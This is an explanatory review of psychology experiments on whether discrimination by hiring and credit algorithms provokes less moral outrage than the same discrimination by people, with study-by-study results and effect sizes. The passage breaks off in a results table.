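# Do harms caused by algorithms provoke less moral outrage than harms caused by people?

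## What moral outrage is, and why a machine might provoke less or more of it

Moral outrage is anger, often mixed with disgust, at an act that the observer judges wrong. People can feel it on behalf of strangers. Since about 2018, psychologists have been testing whether people feel as much outrage when a computer program causes harm as when a person does. This matters because employers, lenders, hospitals and courts now use software for decisions that people used to make alone. Some of that software treats a group, such as women, worse than others, which is called algorithmic discrimination.

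In one story, a recruiter at a software company that hires almost no women rates each application from one to five stars and systematically gives women fewer stars than men. In another version, a résumé-scoring program assigns the stars, with the same result. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, gave several groups of readers pairs of stories like this and found that the program provoked less outrage than the recruiter. They called the gap the "algorithmic outrage deficit".

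### Four responses and four targets

Outrage is only one of the things researchers measure after someone reads such a story. The questions in this table paraphrase the ones Bigman and colleagues asked.

| Response | What it is | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | Anger, often mixed with disgust, at an act judged wrong | How angry, outraged or disgusted are you at these actions? |
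| Blame | The judgment that a given agent is at fault for a harm | Does the company deserve blame for its hiring decisions? |
| Punishment | A cost that people impose, or wish to impose, on an agent because of a wrong | Should the company be punished? |
| Liability | Legal responsibility for a harm; in experiments, participants' opinion on whether a company should bear it | Would you support a verdict against the company? |

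The first row is a feeling and the others are mostly judgments, and the two can differ in strength. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, had 120 online participants read about a violent crime, a white-collar crime or a case of child molestation. On scales from 1 to 7, blame for the criminal averaged 6.36, while anger averaged 4.53 and disgust 3.71. So people can blame someone strongly and be only moderately angry, and putting a machine into the story need not change both by the same amount.

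Responses to a harm can also have different targets. A reader of the résumé story might be angry at the act itself (women getting fewer stars), at the program, at the people who built it or chose to use it, or at the company as a whole. Bigman and colleagues worded their main outrage questions around the act because participants might not think it makes sense to be outraged at an algorithm. When they asked about outrage at the company instead, readers were about equally outraged whether a program or a person had done the scoring. Yet a different group of readers, asked about a lawsuit, held the company less liable when the program was responsible. A sample of Norwegian technology workers felt less outrage at a biased program than at a biased man, but showed no reliable difference in how much they wanted an apology or an audit. Any claim that people are less outraged by algorithms therefore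 needs to specify the response and its target. How people divide blame among the machine, its maker and its user is a separate research question.

### What outrage is supposed to do

Psychologists care about outrage because they think it gets bystanders to act. When people who have lost nothing themselves accept some loss to punish a violator, psychologists call it third-party punishment. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* describes it as a core mechanism for maintaining social norms. Drawing on earlier work, Bigman and colleagues write that outrage moves people to punish unfair behaviour, that the prospect of punishment deters others, and that shared outrage can start collective action, such as a protest or a boycott. Some researchers think that outrage evolved to enforce cooperation within groups.

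Decent evidence links outrage to punishment. Bastian and colleagues found that readers who were more outraged wanted harsher punishment, whatever the type of crime. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* reports that, outside the laboratory, anger was associated with both a stronger wish to punish and more actual punishment, for every form of punishment the study measured. Disgust was associated more selectively, with a stronger wish to gossip.

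*Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (Van Zomeren and colleagues, 2008) pooled 182 effects from earlier research and found that a sense of injustice had a medium-sized effect on people's willingness to act together. The effect was stronger when people felt the injustice emotionally than when they merely understood it, according to the Climate Advocacy Lab's summary. This difference matters here because people may well recognise that a biased program is unfair without getting upset about it. A Penn State article on a review by the psychologists Spring and Cameron describes a study close to the hiring case, in which women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. Those who reacted with anger were more inclined to join action for equal pay and more likely to take part in political action later.

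A very large study of online petitions provides evidence against this. In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.29 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Petitions whose posts expressed more outrage got more likes and reposts, but no more signatures. The study measured outrage in the language of posts, which people can perform without feeling it, so the result doesn't refute the older work on anger and protest. It does suggest that a lot of visible outrage can produce little effort, and that a shortfall in outrage might harm a cause less than one would expect.

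### Is it anything more than anger?

Researchers disagree about whether moral outrage is a distinct emotion. The best-known evidence for doubting it comes from the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, whose abstract appears in the post *Do you get “morally outraged” or just “angry”?*. They distinguished personal anger (somebody harmed me), empathic anger (somebody harmed a person I care about) and moral outrage (somebody violated a moral standard). Participants judged unfair treatment equally unfair whether it happened to them or to a stranger. But their anger was personal or empathic, and the researchers found little evidence of moral outrage.

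*Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2022) found that severe harm combined with culpable intent evoked moral outrage in a way that it did not evoke anger, contempt or disgust, and that only outrage accounted for how much punishment people chose. But ordinary respondents may not separate these emotions so finely. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* cites an earlier study that measured outrage with questions on anger, contempt and disgust, and whose participants did not distinguish among the three. In *Moral anger, disgust, but also sadness*, Vives, Thébault Guiochon and colleagues (2026) asked people which emotions they would expect from onlookers to a wrong, and sadness came up repeatedly when the description centred on the victim.

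Bigman and colleagues set the dispute aside. They averaged people's answers about anger, outrage and disgust, which is reasonable because the three were almost perfectly correlated in their data. But the dispute affects what it would mean to find less outrage at machines. If outrage is by nature a reaction to culpable intent, a machine that seems to have no intent will provoke little of it almost by definition, though it might provoke as much ordinary anger as a person would. If Batson is right, some of what questionnaires record as outrage may be a judgment that something is unfair, expressed in emotional words.

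### Why a machine might provoke less

The leading explanation for a deficit concerns motive. When somebody does wrong, observers ask why, and Bigman and colleagues argue that the answer shapes how angry they get. They distinguish intention, which is acting knowingly and on purpose, from prejudiced motivation, which is ill will or bias towards a group that observers see as the reason for the act. A recruiter who knowingly marks women down acts intentionally whether the reason is dislike of women or a sincere belief that they leave the job sooner, but only the first reason is malicious.

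Hiring leaves a lot of room for this sort of guesswork. One candidate can beat another on education, experience or "fit", so the fact that a man got the job doesn't settle whether sexism was at work, and observers rely on whatever cues they have about the decision-maker. One strong cue is that the decision-maker is a computer program. Research on mind perception, meaning how far observers think an agent can think, plan and feel, usually splits the perceived mind into two parts. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* describes these as agency, which covers planning, thought and self-control, and experience, which covers pain, fear and consciousness. People grant robots a moderate amount of agency and little experience. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and reaches a compatible conclusion, that people treat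 machines as having "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. It is much easier to picture such an entity following a rule that disadvantages women than disliking women.

According to this theory, people see less mind in a machine than in a person, so they see less prejudice in what it does and feel less outrage. The theory can be tested. People should also give a program less praise for favouring equality, because the program didn't mean well. A program with bigoted makers should provoke more anger than one with decent makers, if people think the makers' attitudes carry over. In a car accident, the theory gives no reason to expect less outrage at a machine than at a human driver, because the human driver bears no ill will either.

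It doesn't predict that anger will vanish, either. Hechler and Kessler (2022), in *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment*, varied an offender's intention and the outcome independently. They found that both victims and third parties punished unfair intentions and unequal outcomes, even when nobody intended the inequality.

### Why a machine might provoke more

Bigman and colleagues also give two reasons to expect the opposite, that algorithms would provoke more outrage. The first is scale. A recruiter may wrong hundreds of applicants over a career, whereas a program can process applications without limit and wrong many thousands, and people consider the size of a harm when they judge it. The second is novelty. People tend to judge common misdeeds more leniently than rare ones, because they go from "everybody does it" to "it's acceptable" (if everyone evades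 taxes, tax evasion looks less wrong). Automated hiring was unusual when Bigman and colleagues were writing, so it should not have benefited from this leniency. This second reason weakens as the software becomes more common.

A third reason is that many people object to machines making moral decisions at all. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants disliked leaving such decisions to machines, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. The aversion was also hard to eliminate.

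The belief that machines lack a full mind drives both this aversion and the motive theory, but with opposite effects on outrage. A program without a mind can't be a bigot, which makes its bias less enraging, but it also has no business judging people, which makes using it more enraging. These effects are compatible because they have different targets. The absence of malice should reduce anger at the act and at the machine, while aversion should raise anger at whoever decided to install it. Scale is one of the main reasons to expect more outrage, but experiments may understate its effect. Most hold the harm equal across the human and algorithm versions of a story, and a reader told about one company and its applicants will respond to scale only by imagining the other places where the program might be running.

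### How the experiments measure a gap

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette experiments. Participants read a randomly assigned version of a short invented case, then all answer the same questions. The versions differ in one detail, such as who gave out the stars. Random assignment should make the groups alike in temperament and politics, so a difference in average anger that is too large to be due to chance must come from that detail. But the experiments are not very realistic, because the participants are usually paid volunteers who spend a minute or two on the story, and their answers have no consequences for anyone. Some studies show each participant both versions side by side, which probably makes the contrast between person and machine seem larger than it would in life.

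To compare gaps across studies that use different scales, researchers report an effect size, written d (or g, which corrects for small samples). It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the main outrage study by Bigman and colleagues, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 were 73.40 for the recruiter and 61.10 for the program. Dividing the 12.3-point gap by the standard deviation of about 29 gives d = 0.42.

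A more intuitive measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reader of the recruiter story is angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the program story. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. We divide by √2 because the difference between two random people's scores varies more than one person's score does. For d = 0.42, the chance is Φ(0.30), or about 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The reader of the program story is therefore angrier in roughly 38 pairs out of 100. A d of 0.2 gives 56%, and a d of 0.8 gives 71%. These percentages are approximate because real scores on a bounded scale aren't perfect bell curves. Readers were, on average, angry at the program too, since 61 out of 100 is well above the midpoint.

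Mediation analysis tries to explain a gap by testing whether a third variable that the researchers measured accounts for it. Suppose readers of the recruiter story score 10 points higher on anger and 20 points higher on how prejudiced the decision-maker seems, and that among people who read the same story, each extra point of perceived prejudice goes with 0.4 points more anger. Perceived prejudice then accounts for 20 × 0.4 = 8 of the 10 points, which is the indirect effect, and the remaining 2 points are the direct effect. To see whether the 8 could be due to chance, researchers recompute it on thousands of random samples redrawn from their participants and check whether the resulting range excludes zero. The two effects can also have opposite signs and cancel, as happened with the petitions. Posts expressing outrage spread further, which brought signatures, but among petitions with equal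 spread, more outrage went with fewer signatures.

The weak point is the middle link, because people were randomly assigned a story to read but formed their own views of how prejudiced the recruiter was. The mediation analysis would give much the same result if the influence ran the other way, with people who were already furious concluding that the recruiter was prejudiced. Bigman and colleagues grant that mediation gives only limited support to a causal claim. A stronger test changes the supposed cause directly, for instance by telling some readers that a firm known for mistreating women wrote the program, and then measures whether outrage rises. Even that test isn't conclusive, since learning that a firm is sexist can itself make people angry.

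## The original experiments on discrimination in hiring

The paper that introduced the term "outrage deficit" contains eight studies, most of them about the recruiter and the résumé-scoring program. The recruiter is an HR specialist at an invented company, AeonTech, and the program is called SigmaEvalu8. An external audit attributes the company's lack of women to the star ratings, because only the top-rated applications reach the hiring committee. Bigman and colleagues based the story on a résumé tool that Amazon built and later scrapped. They described SigmaEvalu8 as "an unsupervised self-learning AI system", so readers could suppose that nobody had programmed it to rate women lower.

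The researchers preregistered every study except Study 5, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. Most participants were North Americans who were paid less than a dollar to take part through Prolific (a website for paid research) or Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks). The results exclude people who failed simple attention checks, such as a question about whether a person or a program had done the screening.

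### How prejudiced a program seems

In Study 1 the researchers tested only the first step of their theory, that people see less prejudice in a program than in a person, and did not ask about outrage. They had 240 Americans each read one version of the story and then rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the specialist or the program was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire women for high-skilled jobs. The average was 72.43 for the specialist and 54.04 for the program (d = 0.69). The program's score is lower, but it is still surprisingly high for statements like "SigmaEvalu8 dislikes women".

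Readers also thought the program much more objective than the specialist (51.04 against 25.45, d = 1.04). The oddest result is that they agreed less with three statements about discrimination when rating the program (80.17 on average) than when rating the specialist (89.09). The story states as a fact that SigmaEvalu8 systematically gave women fewer stars, and one of the three statements was only that it "treated men and women differently". Some readers apparently take such words to imply bad motives and hesitate to apply them to software.

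Asking whether a program dislikes women might plant the idea, so the researchers also ran a version without leading questions. Another 240 people read about a married couple who owned everything jointly and applied for credit cards. Either an employee or a program gave the husband a limit of $10,000 and the wife a limit of $500. Participants explained the decision in their own words, and two coders, who could not see whether an answer was about a person or a program, scored each explanation from 1 (clearly just statistics) to 5 (clearly sexist). The averages were 4.35 for the employee and 3.55 for the program (d = 0.74). One participant wrote that the husband was likely earning more and that the program had factored this in. The first pair of coders, who followed the preregistered instructions, hardly agreed with each other, so a second pair scored the explanations using new instructions.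 The result was the same under both sets of instructions.

### The outrage gap and its replications

In Study 2, the paper's central study, participants read almost the same AeonTech story. They rated the decision-maker's prejudice and then their own outrage, which was 12.3 points lower for a program than for a person (d = 0.42).

The researchers did not get this result with the first 240 people they recruited, when p was .098. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large by chance if the two stories really provoke equal outrage, and psychologists usually want it below .05. The researchers then preregistered an extension and recruited more people, for a total of 804. This is risky because every extra look at the data raises the chance that a fluke will pass the test. A fluke is very unlikely here, since the gap in the full sample is nearly six times its standard error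 (the typical size of chance variation). The size of the gap is less certain. In a sample of about 240, a p of .098 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.2. If that first gap was in the predicted direction, the people who joined later must have shown a gap of about 0.5 to bring the overall figure to 0.42.

In the mediation analysis, perceived prejudice accounted for the whole difference. The indirect effect through prejudice was 13.1 points, slightly more than the 12.3-point gap, and the remaining direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But readers also thought the program's discrimination was less intentional than the specialist's (54.13 against 74.77), and that gap was larger than the one for prejudice. When the researchers entered both variables in one analysis, prejudice accounted for about 10.6 points and intention for about 4.1. They conclude that motive matters beyond intention,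 but grant that intention may also contribute.

Among people who had read the same story, each extra point of perceived prejudice was associated with 0.85 points more outrage. Ratings that move together this closely may both reflect a general readiness to condemn what happened. If they do, the mediation result, in which one rating statistically "explains" the other, doesn't mean much.

The basic gap in outrage is better supported, because the researchers found it repeatedly. They ran five replications, labelled A to E, in which the person or program had "ultimate power" over hiring and didn't merely screen applicants. In the stories about race, for example, the decision-maker penalised any résumé containing the word "Black", as in "Black People in STEM". The table lists all the paper's comparisons between outrage at discrimination by a person and by a program. Study 2 used a scale from 0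 to 100, and the others used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | Who lost out | Participants recruited | Outrage: person | Outrage: program | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | Women | 804 | 73.40 | 61.10 | 0.42 |
| Replication A | Black applicants | 122 | 6.42 | 5.55 | 0.80 |
| Replication B | Applicants over 40 | 241 | 5.83 | 5.40 | 0.34 |
| Replication C | Women | 241 | 6.20 | 5.62 | 0.46 |
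| Replication D (UK) | Women | 1,503 | 6.22 | 5.93 | 0.26 |
| Replication E | Black applicants | 240 | 6.19 | 5.74 | 0.39 |
| Study 5 (Norway) | Women | 206 | 6.60 | 6.16 | 0.34 |
| Study 6 | Women | 964, across four versions | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.28 |

Weighted by sample size, the comparisons average about d = 0.35. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen reader of the story about a person is angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the story about a program about 60% of the time. The largest gap, d = 0.80, comes from the smallest sample, in the researchers' first study, which they did not preregister. The smallest gap comes from the largest sample, which they chose to resemble the UK population. Small early studies in psychology often overstate an effect, so the UK figure deserves more weight than the 0.80.

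Replications A and E used nearly the same story about race, but the gap in E was half as large. One difference is that the questions in A were partly about the decision-maker ("CompNet is unjust"), while those in E were about the actions. People may be reluctant to call a program unjust even when they think it did something unjust. But A had so few participants that chance could also explain why the gaps differed.

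These replications also used a broader measure than Study 2 did. Only two of the five questions were about being outraged. The other three asked whether the decision-maker or its actions were unjust, immoral or wrong, so the scores combine anger with moral judgment. However, Replications A to D contained no questions about prejudice. That rules out one worry about Study 2, that asking people whether a program is sexist reminds them that it can't be, and makes them less angry before they rate their anger.

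The UK sample was large enough to compare men and women. Men's outrage fell from 6.06 for the person to 5.62 for the program. Women were more outraged overall, and their outrage fell only from 6.39 to 6.23, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052). The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as a question for further research. It could mean that people who belong to the wronged group care less about who wronged them. It could also be an artefact of the scale, because women's ratings were already close to the maximum of 7, which left little room for more outrage at the person.

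### Anger at the company

In Study 3 the researchers asked about outrage at the company instead of the act, and the deficit disappeared from the final ratings. They measured outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices twice in the same 482 Americans, first after participants learned who screened the applications and again after they learned that the screening had kept women out.

| Who screened the applications | Outrage before the discrimination | Outrage after it | Rise |
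|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 23.58 | 64.50 | 40.92 |
| HR specialist | 11.42 | 60.15 | 48.73 |

After the discrimination, people were no less angry at the company that used a program than at the one that relied on a person. They were 4.35 points angrier on average, a difference small enough to be chance (p = .144). Only the rise in anger was smaller, by about 8 points (p = .013), because the use of an algorithm had already annoyed people before the discrimination. Bigman and colleagues had predicted the smaller rise and count it in favour of their theory, and perceived prejudice accounted for about 5 of the 8 points. They also concede that the final scores may show a limit on when the outrage deficit occurs.

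The final level of outrage matters more than the rise for predicting how much public anger a company would face, because people who read in the news that a company's software rejected women learn about the software and the sexism together. Study 3 detected no deficit in outrage at the company, and its data are evidence against a large one. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from about 1.5 points less outrage at the company with the program to about 10 points more. A deficit of 12 points, as in Study 2, is far outside this range.

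The researchers note that asking the same people twice could inflate the second rating, because participants who have just said that a company's algorithm annoys them may want to stay consistent. They also point out that a statement like "I am outraged by AeonTech's hiring practices" may refer to the algorithm the first time and to the sexism the second time. In that case, subtracting one score from the other makes little sense, which is a bigger problem for the finding of a smaller rise in outrage than for the finding about final levels of outrage.

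Even before the program had done anything wrong, participants thought it less acceptable for it to screen résumés than for the specialist to do so (57.38 against 73.37, d = 0.74). Expected bias is probably not the reason. In an earlier version of the paper, posted as a preprint while it was under review, Bigman and colleagues analysed a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 2,090 Americans read about computer programs that score and rank job applicants. About three quarters said they would not apply for a job that used one, and fewer than 2% of these people mentioned fairness or bias. Among those who would apply, the most common reason, given by 42.6%, was that a program would be fairer. People can therefore dislike automated hiring while believing it is less prejudiced than hiring by people.

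Study 4 did show a small deficit at the company level. Participants read about two companies side by side, one with a program and one with an HR specialist. Half of the participants read that both companies were among the worst 5% of technology companies for gender equality, and they judged the company with the program less negatively than the one with the HR specialist (54.44 against 59.74). The other half read that both were among the best 5%, and they judged the company with the program less positively (41.88 against 50.83). The researchers had predicted this "praise deficit" from their motive theory.

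A general dislike of automated hiring could also explain the lower praise. People who felt that way would give a company using the program less praise and more criticism whatever its record. Participants did feel *more* negative about the company with the program when women did well (28.20 against 20.23), which nobody had predicted. The wording may have added to this, since in the "equality" stories the program and the specialist systematically rated women higher than men, which some readers would call discrimination. Unlike the motive theory, however, general dislike can't explain why people were more lenient towards the program when women lost out.

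The two studies gave different results on whether people judge a company less harshly when a program, rather than a person, discriminates. Bigman and colleagues suggest that Study 4's side-by-side format made the contrast between person and program more noticeable, or that its measure was more sensitive to motive. That measure averaged three ratings (deserving blame, deserving punishment and the participant's own anger), so we can't tell from the average which of them fell. In their published abstract, Bigman and colleagues write that people are "less likely to hold the organization responsible" for algorithmic discrimination. Study 4 weakly supports this claim, but Study 3 does not support it for anger.

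### Technology workers in Norway

If the deficit came from ignorance about how software works, people in the industry should show less of it. In Study 5, the researchers recruited employees through the HR managers of five Norwegian companies that supply technology to banks. Participants imagined that either a specialist called Mr. Davie or a program called COMPNET had controlled the hiring of engineers at their own company for two years and had penalised every résumé that used the word "women's". Of the 206 people who finished the survey, 51 failed the attention check, which left 155.

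These workers were less outraged at the program than at Mr. Davie (6.16 against 6.60 out of 7). The gap grew with self-rated knowledge of AI, from no reliable difference at one standard deviation below the average to about 0.9 points at one standard deviation above it. This was mostly because people who claimed more knowledge tended to report less outrage at the program. Bigman and colleagues conclude that ignorance does not cause the outrage deficit. That seems right, with the caveat that participants rated their own knowledge by comparing themselves with the average Norwegian, and people who are confident about AI may also tend to like it.

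The workers' outrage differed between the two versions, but their demands did not differ significantly. The researchers asked how far the company should apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, and whether it should fire Mr. Davie or discard COMPNET. They also found no significant difference in how worried participants would be. If weaker anger does harm by weakening demands for correction, the result on demands is the most relevant in the paper, and it found no sign of that harm. But the evidence is weak, because with 155 people the study had a good chance of detecting only gaps of about d = 0.45 or more, and the outrage gap itself was smaller than that.

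### Testing the motive explanation

In both of the paper's experiments on the cause of the deficit, the researchers varied how prejudiced a program seemed and then measured outrage. In Study 6 they did this by describing the program's makers differently. All participants read that Amazon's hiring system had discriminated against women. Some read that the culprit was Mr. Davie, and others that it was a program, with no information about who had made it. Two more groups learned that a company called Beyond Computers had developed the program. In one version men had founded the company, 95% of its programmers were men, it paid men more, and it had a reputation in the industry for being hostile to women. In the other version women had founded the company, and it employed equal numbers of male and female programmers and paid them equally.

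| Version | Perceived prejudice (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Program, sexist makers | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Program, makers not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Program, egalitarian makers | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Participants were as outraged at a program with sexist makers as they were at Mr. Davie. They were much less outraged at a program with egalitarian makers than at one of unknown origin. Outrage differed by 0.87 points between the programs with sexist and egalitarian makers, more than twice the 0.33-point difference between Mr. Davie and the program of unknown origin, so the makers' reputation affected outrage more than whether the decision-maker was human.

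As in Study 2, the smaller of these differences became significant only after the researchers added participants. With the planned 480, the comparison between Mr. Davie and the unexplained program was not significant (p = .115), and the researchers preregistered and recruited another 480. In the full sample, p was .006. Doubling that figure, a simple correction for analyzing the data twice, gives .012, which is still below the usual .05 threshold.

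Study 6 is the best support for the motive theory. But Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the anger at a sexist company could have affected participants' ratings of the program without changing how they saw its motives. It's also unclear whose prejudice participants had in mind. The researchers suggest that people may feel a bad maker contaminates a product, much as they would refuse to wear a shirt that had belonged to Hitler, or that they may think sexist programmers write their sexism into the code. In the second case, the motive that angers them belongs to the programmers. Another 183 people, asked why a screening algorithm had discriminated, agreed about equally with three explanations: that it copied earlier decisions, that it followed its programmers' beliefs, and that it decided independently.

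Study 7 avoided this problem by leaving the makers out. All 801 participants read about SigmaEvalu8, and only the description of how it worked varied. One group read that it was "a mathematical process" that extracted useful features from data, while the other read that it was "just like a human being", with its own tastes and opinions. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.42 to 59.79, as the researchers had predicted, but it did not raise outrage, which averaged 51.83 with the humanlike description and 52.12 with the mathematical one.

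The researchers explain this as two effects that cancelled each other out. In their mediation analysis, the extra prejudice that participants saw in the humanlike program should have added about 9 points of outrage, but some other effect of the description removed about 9 points. They suggest that people trust and forgive humanlike machines more readily, which earlier research supports. But they did not measure trust or forgiveness in this study, so their explanation of the second effect is a conjecture. A less favourable reading is that perceived prejudice doesn't cause much outrage. Participants who read the humanlike description learned that the program had formed "humanlike preferences for a particular social category". Those who then agreed that it was prejudiced may just have been repeating what they had read, without getting any angrier. The 9 points depend on the assumption that the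 correlation between prejudice and outrage is causal, which Study 7 was supposed to test.

Another difficulty comes from a conference poster co-written by one of the original researchers. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people saw an algorithm as *more* motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. In their abstract, the researchers note the contrast with earlier work but do not explain it. At the very least, people's tendency to see less prejudice in programs must depend on details of the scenario. If the motive theory is correct, people should also be more outraged by the algorithm than by the human in these cases.

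### Liability for intentional discrimination

In Study 8, participants read the AeonTech story, rated the decision-maker's prejudice and then learned that a group of female programmers was suing the company. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 66.58 when the HR specialist had given the women lower ratings and 49.08 when the program had (d = 0.61). This is the largest gap between person and program in the paper's eight main studies, apart from the gaps in ratings of prejudice, intention, objectivity and acceptability.

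The result applies only to lawsuits for *intentional* discrimination, which is one type of claim under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers told participants that such a claim requires discriminatory intent and, "in other words", intentional prejudice. All three liability questions were about intent or prejudice, including whether the company "acted out of intentional prejudice". Someone who follows that rule and thinks that a self-learning program has no feelings about women should give the company with the program a lower score. It's also no surprise that perceived prejudice accounted for about 13 of the 17.5 points, since the instructions had made prejudice the test for liability. The study can't show whether people would excuse the company in a lawsuit that depended on the harm to women rather than on anyone's state of mind.

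All 240 participants were men, because the researchers wanted responses from people outside the group that suffered the discrimination. Men showed the larger outrage gap in the UK sample, so the difference in outrage at the specialist and the program might be smaller in a group that included women.

Bigman and colleagues write that the deficit need not be irrational or a bias, since algorithms may well discriminate less than people do. They add that biased software is easier to correct than a biased person, which might be why people are less angry about it, but they did not test this. It is not unreasonable to react less strongly to a fault that is easy to fix. The researchers are concerned about what happens if the weaker reaction means that nobody fixes it.

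### A finding about stereotypes that did not last

The preprint contained six studies and ended, in place of the liability study, with an experiment on whether algorithmic discrimination makes people believe the stereotype behind it. Bigman and colleagues had 481 North Americans read that an employee or a program gave immigrants from Central and South America half the credit limit of US citizens with the same job and salary. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 5, such as that it can take time for immigrants to learn financial responsibility. Agreement averaged 3.02 after the program story and 2.84 after the employee story (d = 0.18, p = .054).

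That difference is very small, and it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test. The preprint's abstract nevertheless reported as a finding that people are more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after algorithmic discrimination. The published abstract does not mention stereotypes and reports the liability result instead. In Study 3 of the published paper, participants also rated whether men are statistically better at maths than women, and their answers were practically identical whether a program or a specialist had discriminated (19.81 and 19.67 out of 100).

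*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a later paper on reactions to algorithmic harm, repeats the abstract's claim as an established result, alongside the outrage deficit. In *When AI Discriminates*, Akay (2025) looked for a related effect in Turkey and the United States. Participants who read about discrimination against women, whether by AI or by people, had much the same attitudes to women and feminists afterwards as those who had read about something unrelated.

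## Later tests with public bodies, prices and people judging their own case

In the original experiments, participants judged how companies had treated other people, mostly in hiring. Later researchers tested reactions to government agencies, insurance prices and decisions about the participants themselves. Some again found less outrage at algorithms than at people, occasionally by a larger margin than before, while others found no difference or more outrage at algorithms.

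### A public agency in the Netherlands

The most serious contrary result comes from a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found that citizens hold a public organisation no less responsible when an algorithm discriminates in a public service than when a human does. They concluded that public bodies can't escape responsibility for discrimination by delegating decisions to AI.

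The participants were probably more representative of the public than the paid volunteers in most of this research. *On accountability of public agencies (automated vs non-automated decision-making)*, a vignette questionnaire archived by Busuioc and Weißmüller, covers the same comparison and is very likely from the same experiment. It went to a standing Dutch survey panel in March and April 2023, with one randomly chosen adult per household. Of the 3,049 people invited, 2,505 (82%) responded.

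A small sample doesn't explain the result either. With 2,483 people split evenly between a human and an algorithm, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d = 0.11. The outrage gaps in the original experiments averaged about 0.35. An uneven split would make the Dutch study somewhat less sensitive, but it would still almost certainly have detected a gap in responsibility as large as the earlier gap in outrage.

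However, the Dutch researchers measured responsibility, whereas the original outrage deficit was a difference in anger at an act. Bigman and colleagues also found no deficit in the final ratings when they asked about anger at the company. The Dutch result therefore mainly counts against the broader claim in Bigman and colleagues' abstract, that people are less likely to hold the organisation responsible, and does not show whether Dutch citizens were less angry.

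The experiment did find that participants assigned more responsibility for the discrimination when the algorithm had been developed in-house than when it came from outside. This may be because people hold both the developer and the deployer responsible, and an agency that builds its own system is both. The difference complicates the main result. Even if responsibility for algorithms, averaged over both kinds, matches responsibility for human officials, an agency that bought its system could still be held slightly less responsible than one whose official discriminated. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could create gaps in accountability.

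### Algorithms that seem worse than people

In the Dutch experiment, using an algorithm gave the organisation no advantage. In the poster by Surdel and colleagues, participants saw an algorithm as more sexist than a person, and this perception mediated their other social judgments. If that result holds up, it supports the motive theory's claim that perceived motive matters but reverses its claim that machines seem to have better motives than people.

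It's hard to know how much weight to give this result. It comes from a poster with a three-sentence abstract, no fuller version seems to have followed, and it conflicts with a fairly large difference in the original experiments. One guess is that the two sets of studies differed in how much they told participants about a pattern of discrimination. A man who turns down one woman could have had many reasons, whereas a program that turns down one woman for being a woman presumably does it to all of them. In the AeonTech story, an audit had already established that both the specialist and the program discriminated systematically, which would remove this difference.

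Another possible explanation is the order or format of the questions, but the evidence on order effects doesn't support it. A team led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI and by human recruiters, and randomised which question came first. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who thought about AI first worried more about human recruiters, and people who thought about human recruiters first worried less about AI. Comparison therefore makes the human look worse and the machine look better. This might help to explain why Bigman and colleagues found a deficit at the company level when they showed two companies side by side, but it can't explain why an algorithm would look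 more sexist than a person.

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a survey experiment by the American research organisation RAND, Americans also judged algorithms more severely than humans for otherwise identical decisions about employment or unemployment. They were more likely to see algorithmic decision-making as unfair and error-prone. RAND calls this an "algorithmic penalty".

The penalty is compatible with an outrage deficit because people can believe that a program assesses applicants poorly but has no ill will toward women. Answers to RAND's general questions about fairness and error would reflect the first belief, while answers to questions about prejudice would reflect the second. The original experiments give this reading some support, but RAND's results alone don't show whether its respondents would have been angrier at a biased recruiter than at a biased program.

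### China, Turkey and the United States

Two later sets of experiments are closer to the original design, and both found weaker reactions to AI. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, a paper in a Chinese psychology journal, compared responses to an AI and a human that discriminated by education, age or gender. They measured what they call moral cognition, moral emotion and moral behaviour, which are roughly what people think about a wrong, what they feel about it and what they are inclined to do. All nine comparisons showed a weaker response to the AI. Their means and standard deviations imply these effect sizes:

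| Response | Education | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral cognition | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Moral emotion | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Moral behaviour | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

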